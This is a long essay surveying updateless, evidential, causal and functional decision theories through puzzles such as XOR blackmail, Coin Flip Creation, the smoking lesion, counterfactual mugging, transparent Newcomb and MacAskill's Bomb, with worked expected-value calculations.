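A policy of paying costs 1,000(1 − p) dollars more on average than a policy of refusing. If p is 0.01, paying costs $10,990 on average and refusing costs $10,000. The policy determines whether the letter comes to houses that have termites or to houses that don't, but paying never prevents termites.

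An updateless evidential agent conditions on its policy and not on the letter. It refuses to pay because the probability of termites is p under both policies. A functional agent intervenes on its decision function, finds that p stays the same, and also refuses.

An agent can also use logical dependence while updating on what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues' formula for this combination makes the homeowner pay. In the logical graph, the letter depends on both her decision and the termites. When she supposes that she pays and then updates on the letter, only histories without termites remain. Evidential and logical agents therefore both pay if they update and both refuse if they don't, so the case doesn't distinguish evidence from logical dependence.

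A causal agent doesn't need to be updateless to refuse, since paying does not affect the termites. But if it has termites and is asked what would have happened if it had paid, it must say that the letter would still have come and the termites would still have been there, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. A functional agent would say that no letter would have come.

The calculation for the updateless evidential agent assumed that its policy is not evidence about termites. Suppose instead that people who refuse such letters also tend to neglect their houses, so that termites are 2% likely for refusers and 1% likely for payers. The expected cost conditional on refusing is then $20,000, and conditional on paying it is $10,990, so the updateless evidential agent pays. A functional agent still refuses, because its decision function does not affect whether the house has termites.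 A problem therefore separates the two theories only if it includes a correlation of this sort that the agent should believe applies to itself.

### When a past event selects the algorithm

The cosmic ray problem looks like a possible case in which control and evidence differ. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If a cosmic ray hits the agent, it does the opposite of what it would otherwise have done and then needs a $1,000 check-up. An evidential agent avoids the $100 because taking it would be a sign of damage. Causal and functional agents take the $100 because they treat the probability of a ray as independent of their choice.

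An updateless evidential agent, too, can take the $100, by conditioning on what its procedure returns when no ray strikes. Suppose a ray strikes with probability 0.001. If the procedure returns "$100", the agent expects 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (1 − 1,000), or about $98.90. If the procedure returns "$1", it expects 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (100 − 1,000), or about 10 cents. The calculation requires a prior that gives both outputs some probability, but not a logical graph.

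The post on Ahmed's bet changes the example so that a program replaces the agent's algorithm if it detects cosmic rays. The agent normally takes a red box, but the replacement algorithm takes a green one. "My algorithm returns green" is now evidence of rays in its own right. The post raises the question of whether an agent that determines the output of every program that refers to its algorithm also determines whether there were rays.

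Johannes Treutlein had already published a purer case of this kind, called Coin Flip Creation, in *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017). Omega, a flawless predictor, tossed a coin on the day it created the agent. If the coin landed heads, Omega made an agent that would take one box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega made an agent that would take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty. The agent doesn't know how Omega ensured the choice.

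An evidential agent takes one box, since one-boxing guarantees that the coin landed heads. A causal agent takes both. Treutlein expected timeless decision theory to also take both, because a coin is not a decision algorithm and the agent's output can't determine how the coin lands. He was unsure what UDT would do.

His readers disagreed about it too. One argued that a selfish UDT agent would take one box, because it can be proved from the problem description that one-boxing leads to the million. Another held that functional decision theory rightly takes both boxes, since the coin causes a two-boxer's poor result.

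The contributor who denied that there is a default state offered a different analysis, in which the agent's output doesn't affect the coin but does affect where Omega can use the agent. An algorithm that returns "one box" can't be the one Omega installs after tails. So the agent is choosing which world it will inhabit, and some other agent will inhabit the other one. For illustration, suppose Omega always installs this algorithm after whichever result it fits.

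| Algorithm's output | After heads | After tails | Algorithm's own expected winnings | Everyone's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| One box | It wins $1,000,000 | Another agent wins $1,000 | $500,000 | $500,500 |
| Two boxes | Another agent wins $1,000,000 | It wins $1,000 | $500 | $500,500 |

A selfish agent prefers to return "one box", while an agent that cares equally about whoever gets the money is indifferent. Treutlein concludes that an altruistic evidential agent is also indifferent in a world that branches at the coin toss, because half the branches contain one-boxers whatever the agent does.

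On this analysis, the case doesn't separate evidence from logical dependence either. Omega has to work out what an algorithm returns before installing it, so the installation depends logically on the output. A functional theorist who takes both boxes has either left that dependence out of the graph or thinks an algorithm's output should not be judged by where the algorithm runs. Treutlein drew a similar conclusion from the exchange, suggesting that if UDT counts an output's effect on where the algorithm runs, it may become equivalent to updateless evidential decision theory, at least in such cases. The cosmic ray case supports this argument less well, because nothing inspects the algorithm's output before a ray strikes. The agent therefore needs some other reason to think that its output decides which worlds it appears in.

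In Treutlein's second version, Omega also simulates the agent after creating it, and fills the box according to the simulation. He expects UDT to take one box here, and he finds it odd if the extra step makes a difference, because every agent does the same thing and receives the same money in both versions. The versions differ only in what would happen if the agent gave an output that it does not actually give. If an agent built to one-box had somehow returned "two boxes", the money would still be there in the first version but missing in the second. A logical theorist needs to know what would happen in that case, which an evidential theorist can ignore.

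*No, EDT did not get it right all along* objects that neither version is a proper decision problem, because the coin fixes both the agent's procedure and its winnings. It makes sense to ask which procedure one would like to run in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the procedure, but not in Coin Flip Creation, where the coin has already determined it. A commenter there proposes testing whether we can imagine the agent asking for advice and then following it. We usually can, even if the agent is deterministic, but Omega built these agents to ignore any advice that conflicts with the coin.

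A commenter on Treutlein's original post imagines three teachers who each raise two of Omega's children, one from heads and one from tails. One teaches causal decision theory, another evidential and the third logical. Each teacher ends up with one child who gets $1 million and one who gets $1,000, so the lessons make no difference. Treutlein answers that if the lessons changed the children's algorithms, the correlation would disappear, and that otherwise Omega must have created the children so that they would find the wrong lesson unconvincing. That reply keeps the story consistent, but it implies that spreading evidential decision theory would not make Omega's children any richer. An outsider comparing theories would look for such a gain.

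### A common cause of the act and the harm

In the smoking lesion problem, nothing inspects the agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares set the value of smoking at $1,000 and of avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, an evidential agent expects $990,000 from abstaining and $11,000 from smoking, the same amounts as in Newcomb's problem.

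To apply their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares have to say how the lesion works. In their model, it gives the agent a taste for smoking, and so determines whether the agent runs a decision function with that taste or one without it. The agent can't tell which function it is running. It supposes that the function with the taste returns "smoke" and finds that the probability of the lesion, p, has not changed. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000, and the agent smokes.

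In the smoking lesion problem, an evidential agent refuses to smoke because of a correlation that may not apply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if everyone in the population followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The agent's probabilities are accurate only if other people decide differently and the agent is unaware of both this and its own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

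If the agent does know its desires, it can use the tickle defence, following Ellery Eells. Suppose that 90% of people who feel the urge to smoke have the lesion, whether or not they give in. An agent that notices the urge is already 90% confident that it has the lesion. Smoking doesn't change that probability and is worth an extra $1,000, so the evidential agent smokes too. The defence fails in XOR blackmail, where the act remains informative however much the agent introspects.

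Treutlein accepts the defence but thinks that an agent whose act is still informative should use the information. One reader objected that patients would then choose treatments by confounded correlations rather than by what the treatments do. Treutlein's position is narrower, because he thinks the evidential agent is no longer in the group a medical study describes if the people in the study reasoned differently from the agent or didn't know about the correlation. In that case the agent should smoke, as UDT would. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* makes the same exception for a puzzle in which a soda influences which ice cream people choose. It recommends the ice cream associated with the better soda, unless the earlier subjects didn't know about the link.

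In the remaining case, the study's subjects reason exactly as the agent does and the correlation still holds. Caspar Oesterheld's "Two-Boxing Gene" is meant to be such a case. A gene correlates with how people choose in Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box by looking at the gene. Treutlein reports Dai's answer that if Omega learned what the gene means from a study that included UDT agents, then UDT could commit to one-boxing, and every gene those agents carry would correlate with one-boxing. The study would in effect have computed the agent's output. This gives logical theorists a reason to take one box when a predictor looks only at genes, but the argument would not apply if Omega had chosen its rule without looking at any such agents.

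### Agents that are similar but not identical

In the cases so far, the logical theorist smokes or takes both boxes when the evidential theorist might not. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a forum post from 2022, describes a disagreement that doesn't involve lesions or tampering. It distinguishes an updateless theory that uses conditional probabilities from one that intervenes on logical outputs, and considers two real agents that approximate the ideal theory in slightly different ways, so their algorithms are similar but not the same.

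Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection 1, lone defection 3 and lone cooperation 0. Suppose that the two algorithms give the same answer with probability 0.9, whichever answer the first one gives. Conditioning on its own output, the first agent expects

```
Cooperate:  0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0  =  1.8
Defect:     0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3  =  1.2
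```

so it cooperates. It would do so whenever the probability of agreement was above 0.75. An agent that intervenes on the output of its own algorithm leaves the other algorithm's output alone, because that is the output of a different function. If the other agent cooperates with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 1 + 2r. It defects, and if the other agent reasons in the same way, each gets 1 where they could have had 2.

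The post favours the evidential version. A functional theorist could answer that both algorithms share some core reasoning, and that the intervention should target that. Yudkowsky and Soares already allow something like this, since their predictor doesn't have to run the agent's own code. But the theorist then has to identify the shared reasoning and say how strongly each algorithm depends on it. The evidential agent needs only the 0.9 figure, which it could estimate by watching similar pairs play.

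### Correlation or computation?

Control can be understood as correlation seen from the position of the deciding agent. On this view, when Alice chooses, she learns which complete history is real. Treutlein supports this view by arguing, as Carlsmith does, that the future is as fixed as the past. The view applies in the same way to predictors, copies and similar agents, and it doesn't require a theory of which computations count as the same.

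The view that control of the past is only evidence about it assumes that a deliberating agent may treat her act as evidence about the past. Some philosophers deny this. If they are right, even an evidential agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses the best argument Ahmed found for their position. A gambling addict knows that she has often given in before. Her history is evidence that she will gamble tonight, but it gives her no reason to gamble. If "what will I do?" and "what should I do?" are the same question for someone who is deliberating, then her history should not count as evidence about her act. Schwarz replies that the questions are different, at least when deliberation begins, and that a person who doubts her own rationality can keep them separate throughout deliberation. He agrees with Ahmed that the requirement to treat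 one's act as independent of the past is unmotivated.

The rival view is that an agent controls a past event only if something that led to the event computed or accurately modelled the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by arguing that a causal agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the forecast, but would refuse to commit to not smoking, even before any cancer spreads, because the commitment would not improve its health. So a predictor and a lesion differ even for someone who accepts only ordinary causation. Evidential decision theorists don't have to accept this precommitment test, though. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues that if all the study's subjects make lasting commitments, evidential reasoning favours committing to chocolate in advance, because the commitment itself is then good news.

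The views might also merge. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope to replace the intervention with ordinary conditioning on the logical fact that the decision function returns a given output. That would be an evidential version of their theory, but it would still need a way to condition on false mathematical statements. *CDT=EDT=UDT* introduces a series of posts arguing that all known approaches to counterfactuals are essentially equivalent, given certain assumptions. Its author calls this "the most boring possible answer" and had defended it partly for lack of a good alternative, but later saw another perspective.

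## What if the agent has already seen the state its decision would rule out?

An agent has to decide what to do with its observations, whether it treats its choice as evidence or as the output of a computation. The observations can show that it is not in one of the situations it is comparing, or even that it is in a situation the best policy would have prevented.

### Paying for a branch that did not happen

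Counterfactual mugging is the standard example. *Towards a New Decision Theory* presents it as a world program in which a fair coin decides whether the predictor asks for money or gives it. Here the predictor asks on heads:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and Predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
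        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

If the forecast is always right, the two policies have these results:

| Policy on heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Now suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. The averages are

```
Pay:     0.5 × 0   + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000q)        =  50 + 5,000q
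Refuse:  0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000(1 − q))  =  5,100 − 5,000q
```

Paying is better when q is above 0.505, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss.

An agent that receives the input "heads" knows how the coin landed. Paying would take its balance from $100 to $0, and it knows that the $10,000 is available only in the tails branch. A causal or evidential agent that updates on the coin therefore refuses. An updateless agent still gives the tails branch a weight of one half. Dai allows it to ignore a program that never calls S with the present input, but only if the program is also logically independent of S's output, and the tails branch depends on that output through `Predict`.

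*Embedded Agency* calls this kind of supposition an "observation counterfactual," in which an agent imagines how the world would be if it had observed different facts. As in the card game where Alice hides a High card by also hiding Low ones, the agent accepts a loss after one observation because its response to that observation affects what happens after another.

A commenter under Dai's post suggests a rule that gives the same answer. The agent imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to write a table with the best output for every possible input, and returns the entry for the input it received. The creator fills in the table before the coin toss, so the entry for "heads" is "pay". Another commenter nicknames this "pass the buck" decision theory. The rule makes sense to a designer, but it doesn't explain why an agent that has seen heads should care what the best table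 was before the toss.

### A full box that a two-boxer never finds

In counterfactual mugging, the agent sees heads half the time whatever its policy is. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the policy affects what the agent sees, because the predictor fills the second box only for agents that would take just that box if they saw it full. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes never sees the second box full. "What this agent does on seeing the full box" then seems to describe an event that can't happen, and it is unclear what the predictor predicts.

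*Perfect Predictor*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, raises the same question about Parfit's Hitchhiker. In this problem, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay $100 on arrival. A driver who predicts perfectly never picks up someone who always refuses to pay, so that person never reaches town. Chris Leong points out in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) that supposing such a person is in town contradicts the description of the problem, and every statement follows from a contradiction.

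Leong compares this with a driver who makes rare mistakes. Someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up everyone if the number is 1 and predicts perfectly otherwise. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller. A policy of paying is then worth $999,900, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100. Refusers occasionally reach town, so we can ask in the ordinary way what they do there. It would be odd if this question lost its meaning when the error rate fell from 0.01% to zero, since that change lowers the value of refusing by only $100.

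One solution is to define a policy on inputs, which need not be true reports of the agent's surroundings. For transparent boxes, the program is

```
def world():
    if S("full") == "one box":
        sight = "full"
        box = 1000000
    else:
        sight = "empty"
        box = 0
    act = S(sight)
    if act == "one box":
        return box
    else:
        return box + 1000
```

The program calls `S("full")` before anyone has filled the box. If S returns "both boxes", the box stays empty and "full" never describes what the agent sees. S still has an output for that input, just as a chess program can return a move for a position that no legal game could reach. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) defines the forecast this way, as the predictor's simulation of how the agent responds to an input that represents an inconsistent situation.

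The agent has four policies:

| Output on "full" | Output on "empty" | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---:|
| One box | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Empty | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 |

The agent in the third row always does the opposite of what the contents suggest. A commenter under *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* observes that this agent causes no contradiction, because the predictor forecasts only its response to a full box. The agent finds the box empty and takes it. If the predictor instead forecast the agent's actual act and displayed the forecast, the agent could read it and do the opposite, so no forecast would be right. A decision problem with a perfect predictor must therefore state which input the forecast concerns.

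Leong's 2019 post also proposes that the agent erase some of what it knows. If an agent sees the million, its knowledge is consistent only with taking one box. If it forgets that the box is full, two histories are consistent with what it still knows. In one it sees a full box and takes only that box, and in the other it sees an empty box and takes both. Leong then compares the winnings of whoever reaches the end of each history, whether or not they saw the million.

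Deciding how much to erase can be hard. In Leong's example, taking one box leads to a further choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten everything about how it decides can't work out what one-boxing is worth, because it doesn't know what it would do next. Leong responds by comparing policies that cover all three choices. He later came to think that forgetting the box's contents was not the best way to frame the problem. An updateless agent doesn't need to forget anything, because it can use the observation "full" to look up its output without updating its probabilities.

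### Making an outcome inconsistent

Soares describes how an agent rules out its own situation with the phrase "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent." In the transparent boxes program, a history in which the agent leaves with $1,000 is consistent only if S returns "both boxes" on "full". If S returns "one box" instead, that history contains a contradiction, so the agent avoids that outcome.

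Saying that a decision rules out a state doesn't imply that anything the agent has seen will change. If an agent sees $1,000,000 and decides to take both boxes, the decision doesn't make the money disappear. If the predictor is perfect, this situation never occurs, and if the predictor makes mistakes, the agent leaves with $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this supposition with an agent named Fiona, who sees a full box. When she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a scenario in which she would probably have seen an empty box. Her thoughts are those of a procedure for responding to a full box, and the predictor reasoned about that procedure. If the procedure outputs "both boxes", her own brain probably never runs it with a full box as input.

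When a commenter suggested Soares's phrase, Leong accepted it only in a sense that made it trivially true. Once an agent has several consistent histories to compare, choosing the best one is the same as ruling out the others. But if a deterministic agent and its world are fully specified, the other histories were inconsistent all along, and it seems strange to say that the decision made them so. Leong also thinks an agent can't literally make its present situation inconsistent, since any situation it is really in must be consistent. A programmer can sometimes, though, write a program that will never be in the situation a given input describes.

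This describes the perfect predictor accurately, but it makes the phrase less dramatic. A program that returns "one box" does not destroy a world in which it returned "both boxes". Saying what would have happened if it had returned "both boxes" still requires a counterpossible.

### Does the agent need a view about what exists?

Elias Schmied argues that theories of this kind make sense only with a further claim about reality. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he imagines a near-perfect predictor who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing fact secret. Making the threat has a small cost, so the predictor makes it only if it foresees payment. Nearly everyone agrees it would be good to commit in advance to refusing. Schmied asks about an AI that someone creates and immediately threatens, before it can commit to anything. Refusing will leave it worse off, so he thinks it needs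 a reason to refuse beyond the benefits of being an agent that refuses.

He finds three possible reasons:

- Other branches of reality exist, and refusing helps the agent there.
- Refusing makes the reality containing the threat impossible, so that something else happened.
- The agent might be the abstract computation that determines whether the threat occurs, and not a person whom someone has already threatened.

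Schmied thinks something close to such claims is true. He objects that people who defend functional decision theory, a term he uses loosely to cover updateless theories, often leave these claims unstated and argue about the meaning of "rational" instead. His sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* argues that the necessary metaphysics is true. It also offers a plainer alternative called commitment theory, which he thinks makes the same recommendations in practice.

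Several commenters deny that the agent needs any such claim. One argues that someone can have ordinary views about reality and judge an action by whether it belongs to the best strategy. Another says that a causal agent in a deterministic world also considers acts it will not perform, and rules them out by choosing. On this view, an updateless agent does the same with policies, and some of the histories it rules out contain its present observations. Neither agent has to believe that the histories it rejects exist.

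Schmied replies that when a causal agent considers an act it won't perform, it could make that alternative real by choosing it. The updateless agent instead considers whether its own present reality is impossible, which he considers much stranger to suppose. His description fits an agent facing a perfect predictor, but fits less well when the predictor often makes mistakes.

Suppose exposure would cost the agent $120 and the predictor is right 60% of the time. A policy of paying leads to a threat with probability 0.6, for an average loss of $60. A policy of refusing leads to a threat with probability 0.4, for an average loss of $48. The updateless agent therefore refuses, even though refusing costs $20 more than paying once a threat has arrived. One commenter notes that, with a predictor this poor, an agent that refuses and still receives a threat is just in the unlucky 40%. The agent doesn't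 have to suppose its situation is unreal.

Another argument for refusing is that the agent might be inside the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent facing a blackmailer who has released a computer virus. They note that an agent choosing by policy acts, in a sense, as if it can't tell whether it is observing the virus or is only the blackmailer's prediction. If the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, the agent may really be unable to tell. Schmied objects that many predictors would not reproduce all of the agent's experiences. Uncertainty about location alone would then justify refusing only if the agent gave no weight to the evidence that its experiences are really happening. Another commenter answers that an agent can be sure of its experiences and still use a decision rule that ignores them.

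That answer is consistent, and it shows that the formula doesn't require any claim about what exists. But it gives Schmied's newly created AI no reason to use the formula, because "this belongs to the best strategy" means that the strategy is best by the prior, and the AI now knows more than the prior contains. The AI would have a reason if it believed that other branches exist, or if it cared about what happens in them even if they don't. In his 2009 post, Dai suggests that a general decision theory should consider every mathematical structure, because all of them might exist physically or because we might have preferences about them even if they don't.

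Schmied doubts that anyone would care about another reality without feeling that it was in some way real. But one forum contributor points out that preferences can come in degrees. An agent might care about a branch it isn't in, but less than about its own. Suppose it gives the tails branch of counterfactual mugging a weight of w, relative to a weight of 1 on its own. It pays if 10,000w is more than 100, which means w has to be above 0.01. If the reward is only $101, w has to be above 0.99. A fully updateless agent pays in both cases.

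### A digit of pi as the coin

Dai thinks the belief that all possible worlds exist fits well with refusing to update on ordinary facts, because an agent with that belief has no reason to assign zero weight to worlds it doesn't observe. This defence doesn't extend easily to mathematical facts. In one version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor replaces the coin with the twentieth digit of pi after the decimal point. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 to agents that would have paid had the digit been even.

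Before working out the digit, an agent might reasonably give each answer a probability of 0.5. Its balance would then average $5,050 if it paid and $100 if it refused, as with the coin. But an agent that calculates the digit finds that it is 6, and learns that the branch with the $10,000 was never possible, because no world has a different value of pi. Dai says it seems to make no sense to suppose that impossible worlds exist too.

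The early versions of UDT do update on mathematics. Their mathematical intuition module uses whatever it has worked out. Once it gives an odd digit a probability of zero, paying leaves the agent with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100, so the agent refuses. Dai designed a later version, UDT2, to avoid this, but he doesn't find its solution very satisfying.

Martín Soto explains the difficulty in a 2023 draft report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which a commenter quotes under Schmied's post. With an ordinary coin that landed tails, the predictor can still run the agent's algorithm on the input "heads" and see what it does, because nothing inside the algorithm contradicts that input. Now suppose the game uses the seventeenth digit, which is 3. The predictor has to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even. It can tell a simulated agent that the digit is even,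 but the agent may calculate the digit and discover that this is false. It might then conclude that it is in a simulation.

To prevent this, the predictor would have to alter the agent's calculation so that it also gave an even digit. Soto says nobody has a principled way to identify which part of the agent's computation works out the digit. Suppose the agent calculates pi by two different methods and refuses to pay if they disagree. A predictor that changes only one result forecasts a refusal, while one that changes both might forecast payment. If the predictor instead changes how the agent adds numbers, it may also change how the agent calculates its winnings. Whether the agent gets the $10,000 would then depend on which part of the computation the predictor changed.

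Schmied suggests treating the discovery of a mathematical fact as an experience like any other. An agent that seems to have found that the digit is even could be mistaken, and the digit might be odd. He acknowledges that this is technically difficult but doesn't think it requires belief in impossible worlds, since some part of the agent's computation must be working out the digit. That may be true of a simple program that calls a separate routine for digits of pi, because someone can replace the routine's answer without changing the rest of the program. It is less convincing for an agent that checks its work in many ways. The chance that all the checks are wrong may be far below the 1% or so at which paying becomes worthwhile, so ordinary doubt about arithmetic won't justify paying, as an agent that gave the digit even odds would have done.

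### Knowingly taking less

The most direct objection to updateless choice is that the agent sometimes takes the smaller of two amounts when it can see both. In Schwarz's example, which uses the transparent boxes, someone sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. They will get $1,001,000 if they take both boxes and $1,000,000 if they take only the second. The agent knows what the boxes contain, so the prediction no longer seems to matter. Functional decision theory still recommends taking only the second box.

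Its defenders reply that agents with this policy end up richer. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the expected winnings when the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent takes both boxes if the second is empty. Applied to 1,000 agents of each kind, their figures give:

| Response to a full box | Agents who see a full box | Winnings of each of those agents | Average winnings of all 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
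| Take one box | 990 | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | 10 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Agents who take both boxes do better by $1,000 among those who see a full box, but agents who would take only one do better by $979,010 among all who enter the room. Both comparisons are correct, and neither shows which group an agent who sees a full box should use. The objection assumes that it should consider only agents who have seen the same thing, while the defence assumes that it should still count those who saw something else.

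Causal theorists can accept part of the defence. As with the ordinary boxes, a causal agent would commit in advance to taking one box if it could, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that an evidential agent would too. Soares and Fallenstein likewise note that causal decision theory favours building an agent that refuses counterfactual blackmail. The remaining dispute is whether an agent that never made the commitment should act as if it had. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent can get the same winnings by doing so. But a causal theorist can reply that the winnings came from being predictably willing to take one box, and that once the box is full, taking only one adds nothing to them.

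One commenter under Schmied's post compares the known loss to folding in poker, where a good strategy may require a player to roll a die and fold on some results, even when raising looks better. However, the comparison doesn't support accepting a certain loss. If an equilibrium strategy mixes folding and raising with the same hand, both have the same expected payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. A player who rolls "fold" therefore loses nothing on average by folding instead of raising, while an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind is certain to lose that money.

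Soares does not accept the objection that his view violates the principle that an agent should never pass up a guaranteed larger payoff. In a remark that Schmied quotes, he says that calling him "flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid counterargument, but appealing to this principle is not. His reply makes sense if an agent in front of a full box should not yet assume that its situation is real, because then the larger payoff is not guaranteed. Anyone who does assume that the situation is real will think the objection succeeds.

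The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb that raises the stakes. An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box is free but contains a visible bomb that will kill anyone who takes it, and the right box costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because it foresaw that the agent would take the right box on seeing a bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. For an agent that values its life at V dollars, the average costs are about

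```
Left on seeing a bomb:   V × 10^-24
Right on seeing a bomb:  100
```

An updateless agent takes the left box, and dies, unless V is more than about 10^26. Defenders can say that an agent with this policy almost never faces this choice, but that doesn't help an agent that does face it.

Updateless decision theory recommends the left box only if the agent's prior contains almost no doubt about the predictor. Suppose the prior includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that the predictor's record is fabricated and that someone placed the bomb by tossing a coin. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, the policy of taking the left box then costs 0.5 × 0.0001 × $10,000,000 = $500 on average. Taking the right box costs about $100, so the updateless agent chooses that policy and survives. A person who saw the bomb would have good reason to share this doubt. MacAskill's case excludes it by stipulation,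 and an updateless agent that was certain of the predictor's accuracy would still take the left box while looking at the bomb.
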